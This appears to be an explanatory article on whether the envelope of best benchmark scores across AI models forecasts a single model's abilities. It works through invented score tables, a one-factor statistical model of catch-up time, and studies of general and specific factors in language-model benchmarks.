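# Does the envelope of best scores across many AI systems predict what one system will do?

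## What is the envelope of best scores, and what is it supposed to forecast?

The envelope of best scores is the set of highest scores that any artificial intelligence (AI) model has reached on each of many tasks by a given date. Most of these models are large language models, which learn from very large bodies of text and then answer questions, write software or operate a computer. The scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems marked in a fixed way. One model may hold the record in mathematics and another in programming, so there may be no existing model that matches the whole envelope. Forecasters and risk assessors still often use the envelope to predict what a single system will soon be able to do. Whether that prediction is sound depends largely on why each model got the top score on its task.

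### From a table of scores to an envelope

The envelope is drawn from a benchmark matrix, a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark, and scores in the cells. These matrices can be large. *Included benchmarks*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists 59 benchmarks that the group uses to compute capability scores for 264 models. Many cells can also be empty. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covers 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but only 246 of the 546 cells held a score, because developers no longer routinely report old tests for new models and the early models predate the newer tests. Missing scores affect the envelope less than they affect comparisons of models' averages, because one score is enough to give a column a highest score, while a fair comparison of averages requires a full row for each model.

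An invented matrix with three models and three tasks is enough to show the definitions at work.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 65 | 78 | 68 | 70.3 |
| Model C | 70 | 66 | 74 | 70.0 |
| Envelope | 80 | 78 | 74 | 77.3 |

The best single model is the one with the highest average across the tasks. Here that is B, by a third of a point. The envelope gap is the envelope's average minus that model's average, here 7 points. Each of the three models supplies one score to the envelope. Their averages are nearly equal, and all fall well short of the envelope's. Adding a fourth model could raise the envelope but never lower it, so an envelope over 264 models isn't directly comparable to one over the handful of models on a company's launch page.

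The same idea applies inside a single benchmark. In the item-level envelope, a question counts as solved if any model in the set solves it. Take two models that each answer half of a test's questions correctly, but opposite halves. The highest score on the test is 50%, while the item-level envelope is 100%. Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, give the general formula. If $\mu_{nl}$ is the chance that model $l$ answers question $n$ correctly, the item-level envelope over $N$ questions is

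$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\max_{l}\mu_{nl}.$$

Reaching that score would require sending every question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. This is called oracle selection, and no real user knows in advance which model that is. When each model has one recorded right-or-wrong answer per question, the formula for the item-level envelope simplifies to $1-\beta$, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the envelope's lead over the best single model as $(1-\beta)-a_{sb}$, where $a_{sb}$ is that model's accuracy. Both kinds of envelope tend to be too high when scores are noisy, because the highest of several noisy scores is often high partly by luck, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse.

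### Four forecasts

Suppose the envelope in the table stands today. "One model will soon do all this" could then mean at least four things:

1. Some future model will match the envelope on average, with 77.3 or more over the three tasks.
2. Some future model will match it on every task at once, with at least 80, 78 and 74.
3. The next release will match it, in either of these senses.
4. A future model will have the envelope's shape: strongest on task 1, a little weaker on task 2, weakest on task 3.

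Three invented future models show how far these come apart.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average | Matches on average | Matches on every task | Same shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 68 | 69 | 95 | 77.3 | yes | no | no |
| Model Q | 82 | 85 | 90 | 85.7 | yes | yes | no |
| Model R | 70 | 68 | 64 | 67.3 | no | no | yes |

P falls short of the envelope on two tasks but makes up for it on average with one very high score. Q beats the envelope on every task, but its strengths are in the opposite order. R scores exactly ten points below the envelope on every task, so it has the same shape. A system that matches the envelope on every task also matches it on average, but neither kind of match guarantees the same shape. A system with the same shape may not match the envelope on any task or on average.

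Forecasts about the next release include a date, so they depend on catch-up time, the time from the date of an envelope until one model matches it. Catch-up time also has two versions, because a model can match the envelope on average long before it does so on every task. A new model can even score lower than its predecessor on some tests. In figures that R&D World (2026) collected from the companies' documents, Anthropic's Mythos 5 beat the earlier Mythos Preview on two tests of software repair. But it scored 64.5 against 64.7 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when both models had tools, and 85.0 against 85.4 on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer. Differences that small may well be noise, but a forecast of a match on every task is still wrong if the model falls short by that much on one of them. The more tasks the envelope covers, the more chances there are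 for this to happen.

Sometimes one model nearly matches the envelope. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page compares five models. Fable 5.2 leads on two coding tests and a test of scientific research, while Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%. Fable 5.2's envelope gap over those four tests is about 0.6 of a point. However, Anthropic chose the tests for its own product page, and a broader set of tests might well show a larger gap.

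### The envelope in use

Much of the standard evidence on AI progress is an envelope, though it usually isn't called one. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), charts the best model's score each year on eleven benchmarks, as a percentage of human performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for policymakers, plots the scores of leading systems on four benchmarks in programming, mathematics and science. It also describes current systems as "jagged", meaning excellent on some hard tests and poor at some basic tasks. An envelope hides part of that jaggedness because it keeps only the best model's score on each benchmark, so a weakness shows up only where all the models share it.

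Forecasters then extend such records into the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes extrapolating benchmark trends as an established method, and cites Humanity's Last Exam, where scores rose from roughly 8% for OpenAI's o1 to 37% for another company's model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, does this most explicitly. For each benchmark he takes the running maximum, the highest score any model had reached by each date, and calls it the frontier envelope. He fits a straight line and two S-shaped curves to it, the logistic and the Gompertz, which both flatten towards a ceiling. He chooses between the three with the Akaike information criterion, a number that is lower for a closer fit and higher for each extra parameter. He selects the logistic curve for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects,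 with a ceiling of 94%, and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a ceiling of 92%. For HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, he selects a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 104%. He selects straight lines for GSM8K and MATH, which test school-level and competition mathematics.

These curves only weakly support a long extrapolation. Each is fitted to seven to ten points, and for MMLU the three candidates are nearly tied, at 25.9, 26.1 and 27.0 on the criterion. A ceiling of 104% is impossible on a test marked in percent correct; Krakauer reads it as a sign that progress has not yet levelled off. The ceiling of 92% for GPQA Diamond is below the 94% that Fowler and colleagues measured for the top model on that test. Even with better data, the curves could not predict whether one model will hold all five records at some future date, because Krakauer fits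 each curve separately. A running maximum also never falls, so it would show steady progress even if every new record holder were worse than the last one at everything else.

Epoch AI has openly used the item-level envelope as a forecast. Its *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) covers FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with computer-checkable answers. The best single run of any model solved 29% of the problems, but 57% (165 of 290) had been solved by at least one model on at least one run. Epoch AI calls this second figure "more forward-looking" because if a model can find the right ideas once, later models are more likely to find them reliably. By June 2026, The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter of new benchmark results, listed one model, GPT-5.4 Pro, at 82% on a revised version of the problem set. Allowing for the revision, a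 single model's average score therefore caught up with the envelope's in at most about eight months, though this does not show whether GPT-5.4 Pro solved each of the 165 problems.

The 57% also combines the gain from running one model many times with the gain from pooling different models. GPT-5 alone went from 29% on one run to 46% over 32 runs, which accounts for 17 of the 28 points between the best run and the envelope. A later model could close that part of the gap by doing reliably what GPT-5 did occasionally, without combining the strengths of different models.

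Surveys most clearly show how people draw conclusions about one system from forecasts of separate records. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews a survey of 421 people that covered, among other things, the best scores AI would reach on five benchmarks by the end of 2025. The median forecast was 40% on FrontierMath, against an outcome of 40.7%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, against 80.9%. It was 20 points too low on a set of cybersecurity tasks. The participants' median date for human-level machine intelligence, defined as AIs that are better than humans at every cognitive task, was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reasons that since the forecasters were about right on benchmarks, this would "naively" put the world roughly on track for 2030. The qualifier "naively" is warranted, because fairly good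 forecasts of five separate records are weak evidence about when one system will be better than humans at every cognitive task. The plural "AIs" also leaves open whether the definition requires a single system to do this.

### Correlation, factors and components

Correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, is the simplest statistical tool for finding out whether a table of scores reflects one underlying strength or several. In the invented matrix, model A is best on task 1 and worst on task 2, and model B is the reverse, so the correlation between these tasks is −0.93. It is 0.14 between tasks 1 and 3, and −0.50 between tasks 2 and 3. Adding an older model, D, that scores 30 on every task doesn't change the envelope or the gap, because D doesn't have the best score on any task. But the three correlations jump to 0.79, 0.96 and 0.90,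 because most of the variation in each column is now the distance between D and the other models. This pattern, in which every pair of tasks correlates positively, is called a positive manifold.

Factor analysis explains such correlations with a small number of hidden dimensions. Its simplest form treats each score as the sum of a baseline for the test, a contribution from the model's general strength, and a remainder peculiar to that model on that test. The general factor is the dimension that accounts for much of what scores on different tests have in common, and a specific ability is the part of the remainder that isn't noise. With D in the table, a general factor would place A, B and C close together and D far below them. Specific abilities or luck would then account for much of A's 80 on task 1 and B's 78 on task 2.

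Principal component analysis is related to factor analysis but makes no assumption about hidden causes. The analyst puts all columns on the same scale and finds the weighted sum of test scores, called the first component, that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. For A, B, C and D, the first component has weights of 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60 on the three tasks and captures 92% of the variation, so it is close to a plain average. For A, B and C alone, it still captures 71%, but its weights are 0.62, −0.69 and 0.39. Because the weight on task 2 is negative, this component sorts models by whether they are better at task 1 or at task 2, and a model can score high on it without being strong overall.

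A loading measures how strongly a test's scores follow a given factor, and Krakauer uses the weights of the first component as his loadings. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies the same analysis to a matrix of real benchmark scores. The first component captures about half of the variation, and its weights are all positive, with 0.30 on GPQA Diamond and 0.19 on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. When a test's loading is low, a model's general capability predicts its score less well, so a model other than the strongest overall can more easily hold the record. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places all models on a single numerical scale of capability and uses it to forecast. The leader on this scale is always one real model, so there is no need to join several models' records, but the scale leaves out specific abilities.

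### General strength or specific abilities

What an envelope can forecast therefore depends on whether models lead on different tasks because of general strength or because of specific abilities. If general strength explains the leads, the model that leads on one task should be at or near the top on the others, and the envelope should lie close to the best single model's scores. The next model with more general strength would raise every score together. If specific abilities explain the leads, the envelope combines advantages that different developers obtained by different means, and a single model would have to acquire all of them to match it on every task.

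Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world and the "contingent" world. In the deep world, a developer can only raise one underlying ability, and everything improves with it. In the contingent world, each ability takes unrelated work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, so a large first component doesn't show which one we are in. Epoch AI has a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. Its data has a second component, only borderline significant, on which Anthropic's Claude models stand out as good at carrying out long tasks with tools and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

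In a contingent world, one model could still match the envelope, but that would depend on how easily specific abilities combine, and some probably combine much more easily than others. On FrontierMath, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other model in Epoch AI's collection had solved, and it was the only one with a web search tool. Another developer can add a search tool without making its model much worse at anything else. An advantage gained by training for one kind of task at the expense of another would be much harder to add to another model. If the envelope contains many such advantages, it could be a long time before any one model matches it on every task.

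## How does correlation between abilities set the gap between the envelope and one model?

The one-factor model, the simplest form of factor analysis, uses a single number to describe the balance between general strength and specific abilities. It leaves out a lot, but we can solve it with a few lines of arithmetic that show what we have to assume to forecast from the envelope.

### The one-factor model

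The one-factor model writes the score of AI model $i$ on task $j$ as

$$x_{ij}=\lambda\,g_i+\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;s_{ij}.$$

Here $g_i$ is the AI model's general ability, which is the same on every task, and $s_{ij}$ is its specific ability on task $j$. The loading $\lambda$ is, for now, the same for all tasks. The values of $g$ and $s$ are all independent and follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The square root keeps the standard deviation of each task's scores at 1, because $\lambda^2+(1-\lambda^2)=1$. Two tasks share only the term $\lambda g$, so their scores have correlation $\lambda^2$. The formula omits measurement noise, which would raise a real envelope further.

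At $\lambda^2=1$, the strongest AI model has the best score on every task, so the envelope is that model's profile. At $\lambda^2=0$, a model's lead on one task does not help predict its rank on another.

When tasks are uncorrelated, one model very rarely leads on all of them. In *On functional records and champions*, Dombry, Falk and Zott (2015) call an entry a "champion" if it beats all the others on every coordinate. A particular model among $n$ comes top on all $d$ uncorrelated tasks with probability $(1/n)^d$. Any of the $n$ models could be the champion, so the chance that there is one is $n\times(1/n)^d=n^{1-d}$. With five models, that is one in five for two tasks and about one in two million for ten.

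If abilities are independent, waiting for more models barely helps to produce one that beats all earlier models on every ability. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, count the entries in a sequence that beat every earlier entry on every coordinate. If the coordinates are independent, the average count is below two however long the sequence runs, and that includes the first entry, which always counts. *On Multivariate Records from Random Vectors with Independent Components* (2017) adds that such a sequence always has a last entry of this kind.

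Even when tasks are correlated, new models would eventually stop setting all-round records if general ability stopped rising. Hwang and Tsai cite a theorem by Gnedin for correlated normal scores, which shows that the chance that the $n$th entry is an all-round record falls roughly as $n^{-\alpha}$. Because $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the expected number of all-round records is finite. For ten tasks with the same correlation $\lambda^2$ between each pair, $\alpha=10/(1+9\lambda^2)$, which is 1.22 at $\lambda^2=0.8$. A forecast that one model will match the envelope on every task therefore depends mostly on general ability continuing to rise.

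This gap can exist even if abilities don't trade off against each other. In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2015) imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent. If ten people are four standard deviations above the mean in intelligence, around 500 are three above it. The ten are probably close to average in conscientiousness, but a few of the 500 may be two standard deviations above average in it, and so be richer than the ten. Similarly, the model with the record on a task often has good general ability and an exceptional specific ability.

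### The envelope's lead over equally strong models

Suppose $n$ AI models have the same $g$. On any task they differ only in $s$, so the record is $\lambda g$ plus $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$ times the highest of $n$ standard normal values. A typical model in the set averages $\lambda g$ over many tasks. The expected lead of the envelope over it is therefore

$$\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\;E_n,\qquad E_n=n\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}x\,\Phi(x)^{n-1}\varphi(x)\,dx.$$

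The integral is a special case of the one for ranked normal samples in *Order statistics for normal distributions* (Cook, 2022). $\varphi(x)$ is the height of the bell curve at $x$, and $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a value falls below $x$. The factor $n$ is there because any of the $n$ values could be the highest, and $\Phi(x)$ is raised to the power $n-1$ because the other $n-1$ values must all fall below it.

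A University of Washington table gives $E_5=1.163$ for five models. At a correlation of $\lambda^2=0.8$, the lead is $\sqrt{0.2}\times1.163=0.52$ standard deviations of a task's scores, and at $\lambda^2=0.5$ it is $\sqrt{0.5}\times1.163=0.82$. Because of the square root, the lead shrinks slowly as the correlation rises, and is still 0.26 at a correlation of 0.95.

The envelope gap is a little smaller than this lead because it is measured from the best single model rather than a typical one. The average of a model's specific abilities over $m$ tasks has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{m}$, so the best of $n$ such averages is expected to be $E_n/\sqrt{m}$ above the mean. The expected envelope gap is then $\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,E_n(1-1/\sqrt{m})$. For five models and ten tasks, that is 0.36 at $\lambda^2=0.8$ and 0.56 at $\lambda^2=0.5$.

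It is reasonable to simplify by treating the current leaders as equal in general ability. Among models released by mid-August 2026, the top four scored between 161.1 and 162.5 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which measures general capability. The 90% uncertainty range around each score was about six points wide. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the difference between first and fourth place equaled about five weeks of progress.

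### How long one model takes to catch up

Now let general ability at the frontier rise by one standard deviation a year. This rate is an assumption chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A new model released after $t$ years has general ability $g+t$ and its own fresh set of specific abilities. Let $M_j$ be the highest specific ability among the original five on task $j$, and $s_j$ the new model's. The new model matches the old record on that task if

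$$\lambda t\;\ge\;\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}\,(M_j-s_j).$$

Dividing by the square root gives $kt\ge M_j-s_j$, where $k=\lambda/\sqrt{1-\lambda^2}$. This $k$ is 2 at $\lambda^2=0.8$ and 1 at $\lambda^2=0.5$.

To match the envelope on average, the new model only has to make up the average of $M_j-s_j$, which is $1.163-0=1.163$. It has an even chance of matching the envelope's average after $1.163/2=0.58$ years at $\lambda^2=0.8$, and after 1.16 years at $\lambda^2=0.5$.

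Matching every record takes much longer. When the new model first equals the records on average, its chance of matching the record on any one task is about one half, so its chance of matching all ten is about $(1/2)^{10}$, or one in a thousand. To have an even chance of matching all ten, the model needs a chance $p$ on each task such that $p^{10}=0.5$, which gives $p=0.933$. On a normal curve, 93.3% of values lie below the point 1.50 standard deviations above the mean.

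The remaining ingredient is the standard deviation of $M_j-s_j$. A formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives about 0.67 for the highest of five normal values. The new model's own specific ability has a standard deviation of 1, so the difference has one of $\sqrt{1+0.67^2}=1.204$. The threshold is then

$$kt=1.163+1.50\times1.204=2.97,$$

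which gives 1.48 years at $\lambda^2=0.8$ and 2.97 years at $\lambda^2=0.5$.

| Correlation between tasks ($\lambda^2$) | Envelope's lead over a typical model (standard deviations) | Years to an even chance of matching on average | Years to an even chance of matching all ten records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.52 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.04 | 2.3 | 5.9 |

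The last column treats $M_j-s_j$ as normal, although the highest of several normal values has a slightly skewed distribution. Integrating the exact distribution numerically moves the threshold from 2.97 to 2.98, so the approximation makes little difference here. The assumed rate of progress matters far more, since halving it doubles all the times in the table. Real progress also comes in steps. On Epoch AI's index, no model released between 10 June and 13 August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5, the leader since 9 June.

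In this calculation, matching every record takes about two and a half times as long as matching the records on average, whatever the correlation. At $\lambda^2=0.8$, by the time a model has an even chance of matching all ten records, its average is about 0.8 standard deviations above the old envelope's. A forecaster who treats the envelope as the profile of one future system will therefore tend to predict record-matching scores on that system's weakest tasks too early and to underestimate its average.

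### Changing the assumptions

The calculation assumes five equal models, ten separate tasks and a single newcomer. The next table changes one of these assumptions at a time, with $\lambda^2=0.8$ for all tasks unless stated otherwise.

| Case | Years to match on average | Years to match every record |
|---|---|---|
| Five models, ten tasks, one newcomer | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| Ten models behind the envelope | 0.8 | 1.6 |
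| Thirty tasks | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Ten tasks that draw on only four specific abilities | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Five newcomers, any of which may succeed | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| One of the ten tasks has $\lambda^2=0.2$ | 0.7 | 2.4 |

Adding equally strong models raises the envelope, but by less and less. $E_n$, the expected maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws, is 1.163 for five models, 1.539 for ten and 1.867 for twenty. Ma and Tian (2025), in *Revisit on the Convergence Rate of Normal Extremes*, give the constants that describe the maximum of a large normal sample, and the leading one, $\sqrt{2\log n}$, grows very slowly. Weak models add almost nothing, so the envelope of a matrix with hundreds of models may come from only a handful of them.

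Several mathematics tests may all reward the same specific ability, so ten tests may give a new model fewer than ten separate chances to fall short. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four skill axes to try to account for this overlap. If ten tests drew on only four specific abilities, and the tests for each ability ranked models identically, the every-task time would fall from 1.5 years to 1.2.

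**Unequal loadings.** A single task that depends little on general ability can delay the date when one model matches the record on every task. On a task whose squared loading on general ability is $\lambda^2=0.2$, general progress raises scores half as fast as on the other tasks, and the record is twice as far above the typical model's score. Adding one such task to nine ordinary ones barely changes the average but delays an every-task match by almost a year. If the envelope includes a benchmark that is largely independent of general ability, a forecast of when one model will match every record is mostly a forecast about that benchmark.

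Suppose one of the five models is one standard deviation above the other four in general ability, which is a year's progress at the assumed rate. Over many tasks, the envelope's lead over this model is only 0.07 standard deviations at $\lambda^2=0.8$, and 0.36 at $\lambda^2=0.5$. For most purposes, the envelope at $\lambda^2=0.8$ therefore describes a model that already exists. But the leader still has only about a 9% chance of holding all ten records at $\lambda^2=0.8$, and less than a one in a thousand chance at $\lambda^2=0.5$.

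**Trade-offs.** In the one-factor model, an AI model can by chance have high specific abilities on every task. Training may not allow that if work on one ability takes effort away from another. Suppose each model's specific abilities must add up to zero over the ten tasks. The five equally strong models then have the same average, and the envelope gap at $\lambda^2=0.8$ rises from 0.36 to 0.52. The correlation between tasks falls only from 0.80 to 0.78, so the trade-off would be very hard to see in a table of correlations, even though it widens the gap by almost half.

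A more concentrated trade-off would be harder to overcome. The second component in Epoch AI's data, which contrasts long tool-using tasks with vision or mathematics, could be an example. If a model can gain on one side only by losing on the other, a new model halfway between two specialists starts behind each of them on that specialist's best tasks. It can match both only through general progress, or if its developer finds a way around the trade-off.

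Benchmark scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. Ho and colleagues treat a score as roughly linear in capability except near these limits, and Epoch AI fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each benchmark in its index. The same lead in ability therefore adds fewer points near the limits. On a logistic curve where one standard deviation of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e$ (about 2.7), a lead of 0.52 standard deviations adds 13 points to a score of 50% but only 2 points to a score of 95%.

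Near the top of a benchmark, the envelope gap in points can almost disappear while the difference in ability stays the same. This distorts averages and can shift the date of average parity. It doesn't affect the date of an every-task match unless scores tie at the ceiling, because models stay in the same order as long as scores rise with ability.

### Spread relative to pace

The correlation $\lambda^2$ appears throughout this arithmetic, but it's a poor guide to catch-up time on its own. The reason becomes clear if scores stay in ordinary points. Let $\sigma_s$ be the spread (standard deviation) of specific abilities among the leading models, $\sigma_g$ the spread that general ability produces in the scores of all models in the matrix, and $v$ the number of points a year that general progress adds to each task. Then

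$$\text{correlation}=\frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2+\sigma_s^2},\qquad \text{time to match on average}=E_n\,\frac{\sigma_s}{v}.$$

The correlation depends on $\sigma_g$, the spread produced by general ability, but the catch-up time doesn't. Suppose specific abilities have a spread of 5 points, general ability produces a spread of 10, and progress adds 10 points a year. The correlation is $100/125=0.8$, and a new model matches the average of a five-model envelope after 0.58 years. Dropping the older models reduces the spread from general ability to 2 points, and the correlation falls to $4/29=0.14$. The same five models still have the best scores, so the catch-up time is still 0.58 years.

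The catch-up time can also change while the correlation stays the same. If we keep all the old models and progress slows to 5 points a year, the correlation stays at 0.8 but catching up takes 1.16 years. Something like this could happen in practice, since the pace of progress on Epoch AI's index has varied. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, while earlier non-reasoning models gained 6. At the slower pace, the same specific advantages would take 2.3 times as long to overtake.

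Old models can raise the correlations in a real matrix, as model D did in the invented one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. We therefore can't simply look up the median rank correlation of 0.73 that Epoch AI found across 17 benchmarks in the table above to get a date.

A forecaster needs $\sigma_s/v$, the spread of specific abilities among the leading models divided by the pace of general progress, which gives a length of time. If a typical specific advantage equals six months of general progress, one new model has an even chance of matching a five-model envelope on average after about seven months, and on every one of ten tasks after about a year and a half. If the advantage equals two years of progress, these times rise to a little over two years and about six years.

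## Do benchmark scores rise and fall together across models?

Scores on nearly all pairs of benchmarks correlate positively across AI models. In the main studies since 2023, the average correlation between two benchmarks ranges from 0.56 to 0.84, and one statistical dimension usually accounts for two-thirds or more of the variation between models. However, much of that variation is between small or old models and large or new ones, so it is of limited use for comparing the top models, whose scores form the envelope.

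These shares of variation are closely related to $\lambda^2$, the correlation between tasks in the one-factor model. In that model, $\lambda^2$ is also the share of each task's variation that comes from general ability, so a factor analysis would report a share about equal to the average correlation. A principal component analysis would report somewhat more, because a component also picks up some of the variation peculiar to each test. With $p$ tests and an average correlation of $\bar r$, the first component captures at least

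$$\bar r+\frac{1-\bar r}{p}$$

of the variation, and exactly this much if all pairs correlate equally. At $\bar r=0.5$, that is 60% for five tests but 51% for fifty.

### Three factors, one or eight

The earliest of these studies seemed to be evidence against a single general factor. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models, many from the GPT-3 generation, on 27 tasks from HELM, which covers question answering, summarising, reasoning and next-word prediction. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They chose three factors using a rule that weighs closeness of fit against simplicity, and interpreted them as comprehension (33% of the variation), language modelling (31%) and reasoning (17%). The fit was "somewhat poor", as they expected with so few models, but a second, Bayesian analysis also gave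 three similar factors.

A strong general factor can exist alongside the three factors that Burnell and colleagues found. Their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56, so a first principal component would have captured at least 58% of the variation. They rotated their factors, which means dividing the same shared variation so that each task depends mainly on one factor. Their figure of 33% is therefore not comparable with the share of a general factor. After rotation, any general strength shows up as correlation between the factors. Comprehension correlated at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling, and larger models scored higher on all three factors.

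Later that year, Ilić (2023) reported in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* that a single factor accounted for 85% of the variation in scores across 1,232 models. The models came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely downloadable models on the website Hugging Face. Ilić found the same share among 88 models on GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tests.

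The leaderboard data were likely to produce a high share because 19 of the 22 tests were subjects from MMLU, the multiple-choice academic exam. Ilić had also started with 60 tests and dropped those on which too many models scored close to random guessing, so the hardest ones were missing. When he split the remaining tests at random into two sets, their general factors correlated at 0.99, but both sets consisted mostly of MMLU subjects. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a very different collection of tests would rank the models in the same way. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, had a loading of only 0.57, so the general factor accounted for about a third of the variation in its scores, compared with more than 90% for many MMLU subjects.

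The figure of 66% comes from a separate 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, which used different data. They started with 3,862 leaderboard models and removed near-copies until 591 were left. Scores on the 12 tests they used had an average correlation of 0.73. They had expected to find four abilities borrowed from a theory of human intelligence, but a statistical model with those four abilities didn't yield a usable solution. A bifactor model did fit, in which each test depends on a general factor and some tests also depend on a separate, narrower one. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and the narrower factor covered knowledge and reading.

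Removing the copies probably doesn't explain much of the drop from 85% to 66%, because Ilić and Gignac got very similar results with looser rules that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models. The tests and the method probably matter more. The average correlation was 0.84 in the first study and 0.73 in the second, so a single factor would have accounted for roughly 73% of the variation there. The bifactor model lowers the share further because it assigns some of the common variation to the narrower factor and to pairs of very similar tests.

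The names of tests were a poor guide to which scores were most strongly correlated. The lowest correlation Ilić and Gignac found, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions, while knowledge of law and ethics correlated at 0.98 with knowledge of health. The two mathematics sets had only 51 and 41 questions, so noise was probably part of the reason their correlation was so low.

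In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) found eight factors in a full matrix of scores for 60 models on 44 tasks, including long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. They kept every factor that accounted for more variation than a single average test, and required the factors together to account for at least 85% of the variation. They treated the factors as uncorrelated. Ilić notes that rotations that keep factors uncorrelated make it mathematically impossible to extract a general factor. The eight factors are therefore not evidence that a general factor is absent.

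The eight factors changed little when Maimon and colleagues left out 30% of the models at random. But they were no better than a plain average of the task scores at predicting which models people prefer overall. Across 13 models, the average of the eight skill scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers, compared with about 0.86 for the plain average.

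### The results for newer models

The pattern has held for newer models and harder benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks overall, 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one coding benchmark therefore predicts its rank on a mathematics benchmark nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another coding benchmark.

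Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), using scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. One general factor accounted for 75% of the variation. They chose the number of factors by parallel analysis, which keeps a factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would produce. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor accounted for more than half of the variation in each. None of the ten was nearly independent of the general factor, unlike the task that delayed an every-task match by almost a year in the one-factor calculation.

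The most recent of these studies, *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), found a similar pattern in a July 2026 snapshot of the same company's leaderboard, using 96 entries that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. All pairs of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79, and the first component captured 79.4% of the variation. Parallel analysis again kept one factor, and the four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or long tasks with tools didn't form a separate one.

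Even so, a single number leaves out some useful information. Zhu predicted scores on each benchmark from the other eleven, using either one general factor or three factors. Using three factors lowered squared error on the work-related benchmarks by 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark's variance is 1, and also helped on the other eight benchmarks. This modest gain held for linear prediction methods, which fitted best, but one factor did better with methods based on decision trees.

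The largest data set supports the same conclusion. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analyzed the scores of more than 4,000 models on the six benchmarks in the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. They used confirmatory analysis, specifying six possible factor structures in advance and checking how well each reproduced the data. They preferred a bifactor model, which has one general factor shared by all the benchmarks and a specific factor for each one.

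Hardy and colleagues also predicted individual answers that they had held back. They scored these predictions by AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than an incorrect one. The AUC was 0.90 with the general factor alone and 0.95 with the benchmark-specific factors added. Six separate factors with no general one also reached 0.95, but fitted the correlations between benchmarks worse. So the general factor is needed to explain those correlations, but a model's specific strength on a benchmark also helps predict its answers there.

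### How much is size and age?

Putting models of very unequal ability in one table can easily produce a positive manifold, as including the weak model D did in the invented matrix. The Open LLM Leaderboard does this on a large scale, with models ranging from under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

The correlation between two benchmarks can change sign when the set of models changes. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) found that scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning about written stories, had a correlation of about 0.50 across 4,576 of these models, but −0.64 in a selected group of 188. They attribute the reversal to size, because larger models do better on both tests, which hides the negative relation within the selected group. They stress that this relation is specific to the group they selected, so it doesn't show that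 the two skills conflict in general.

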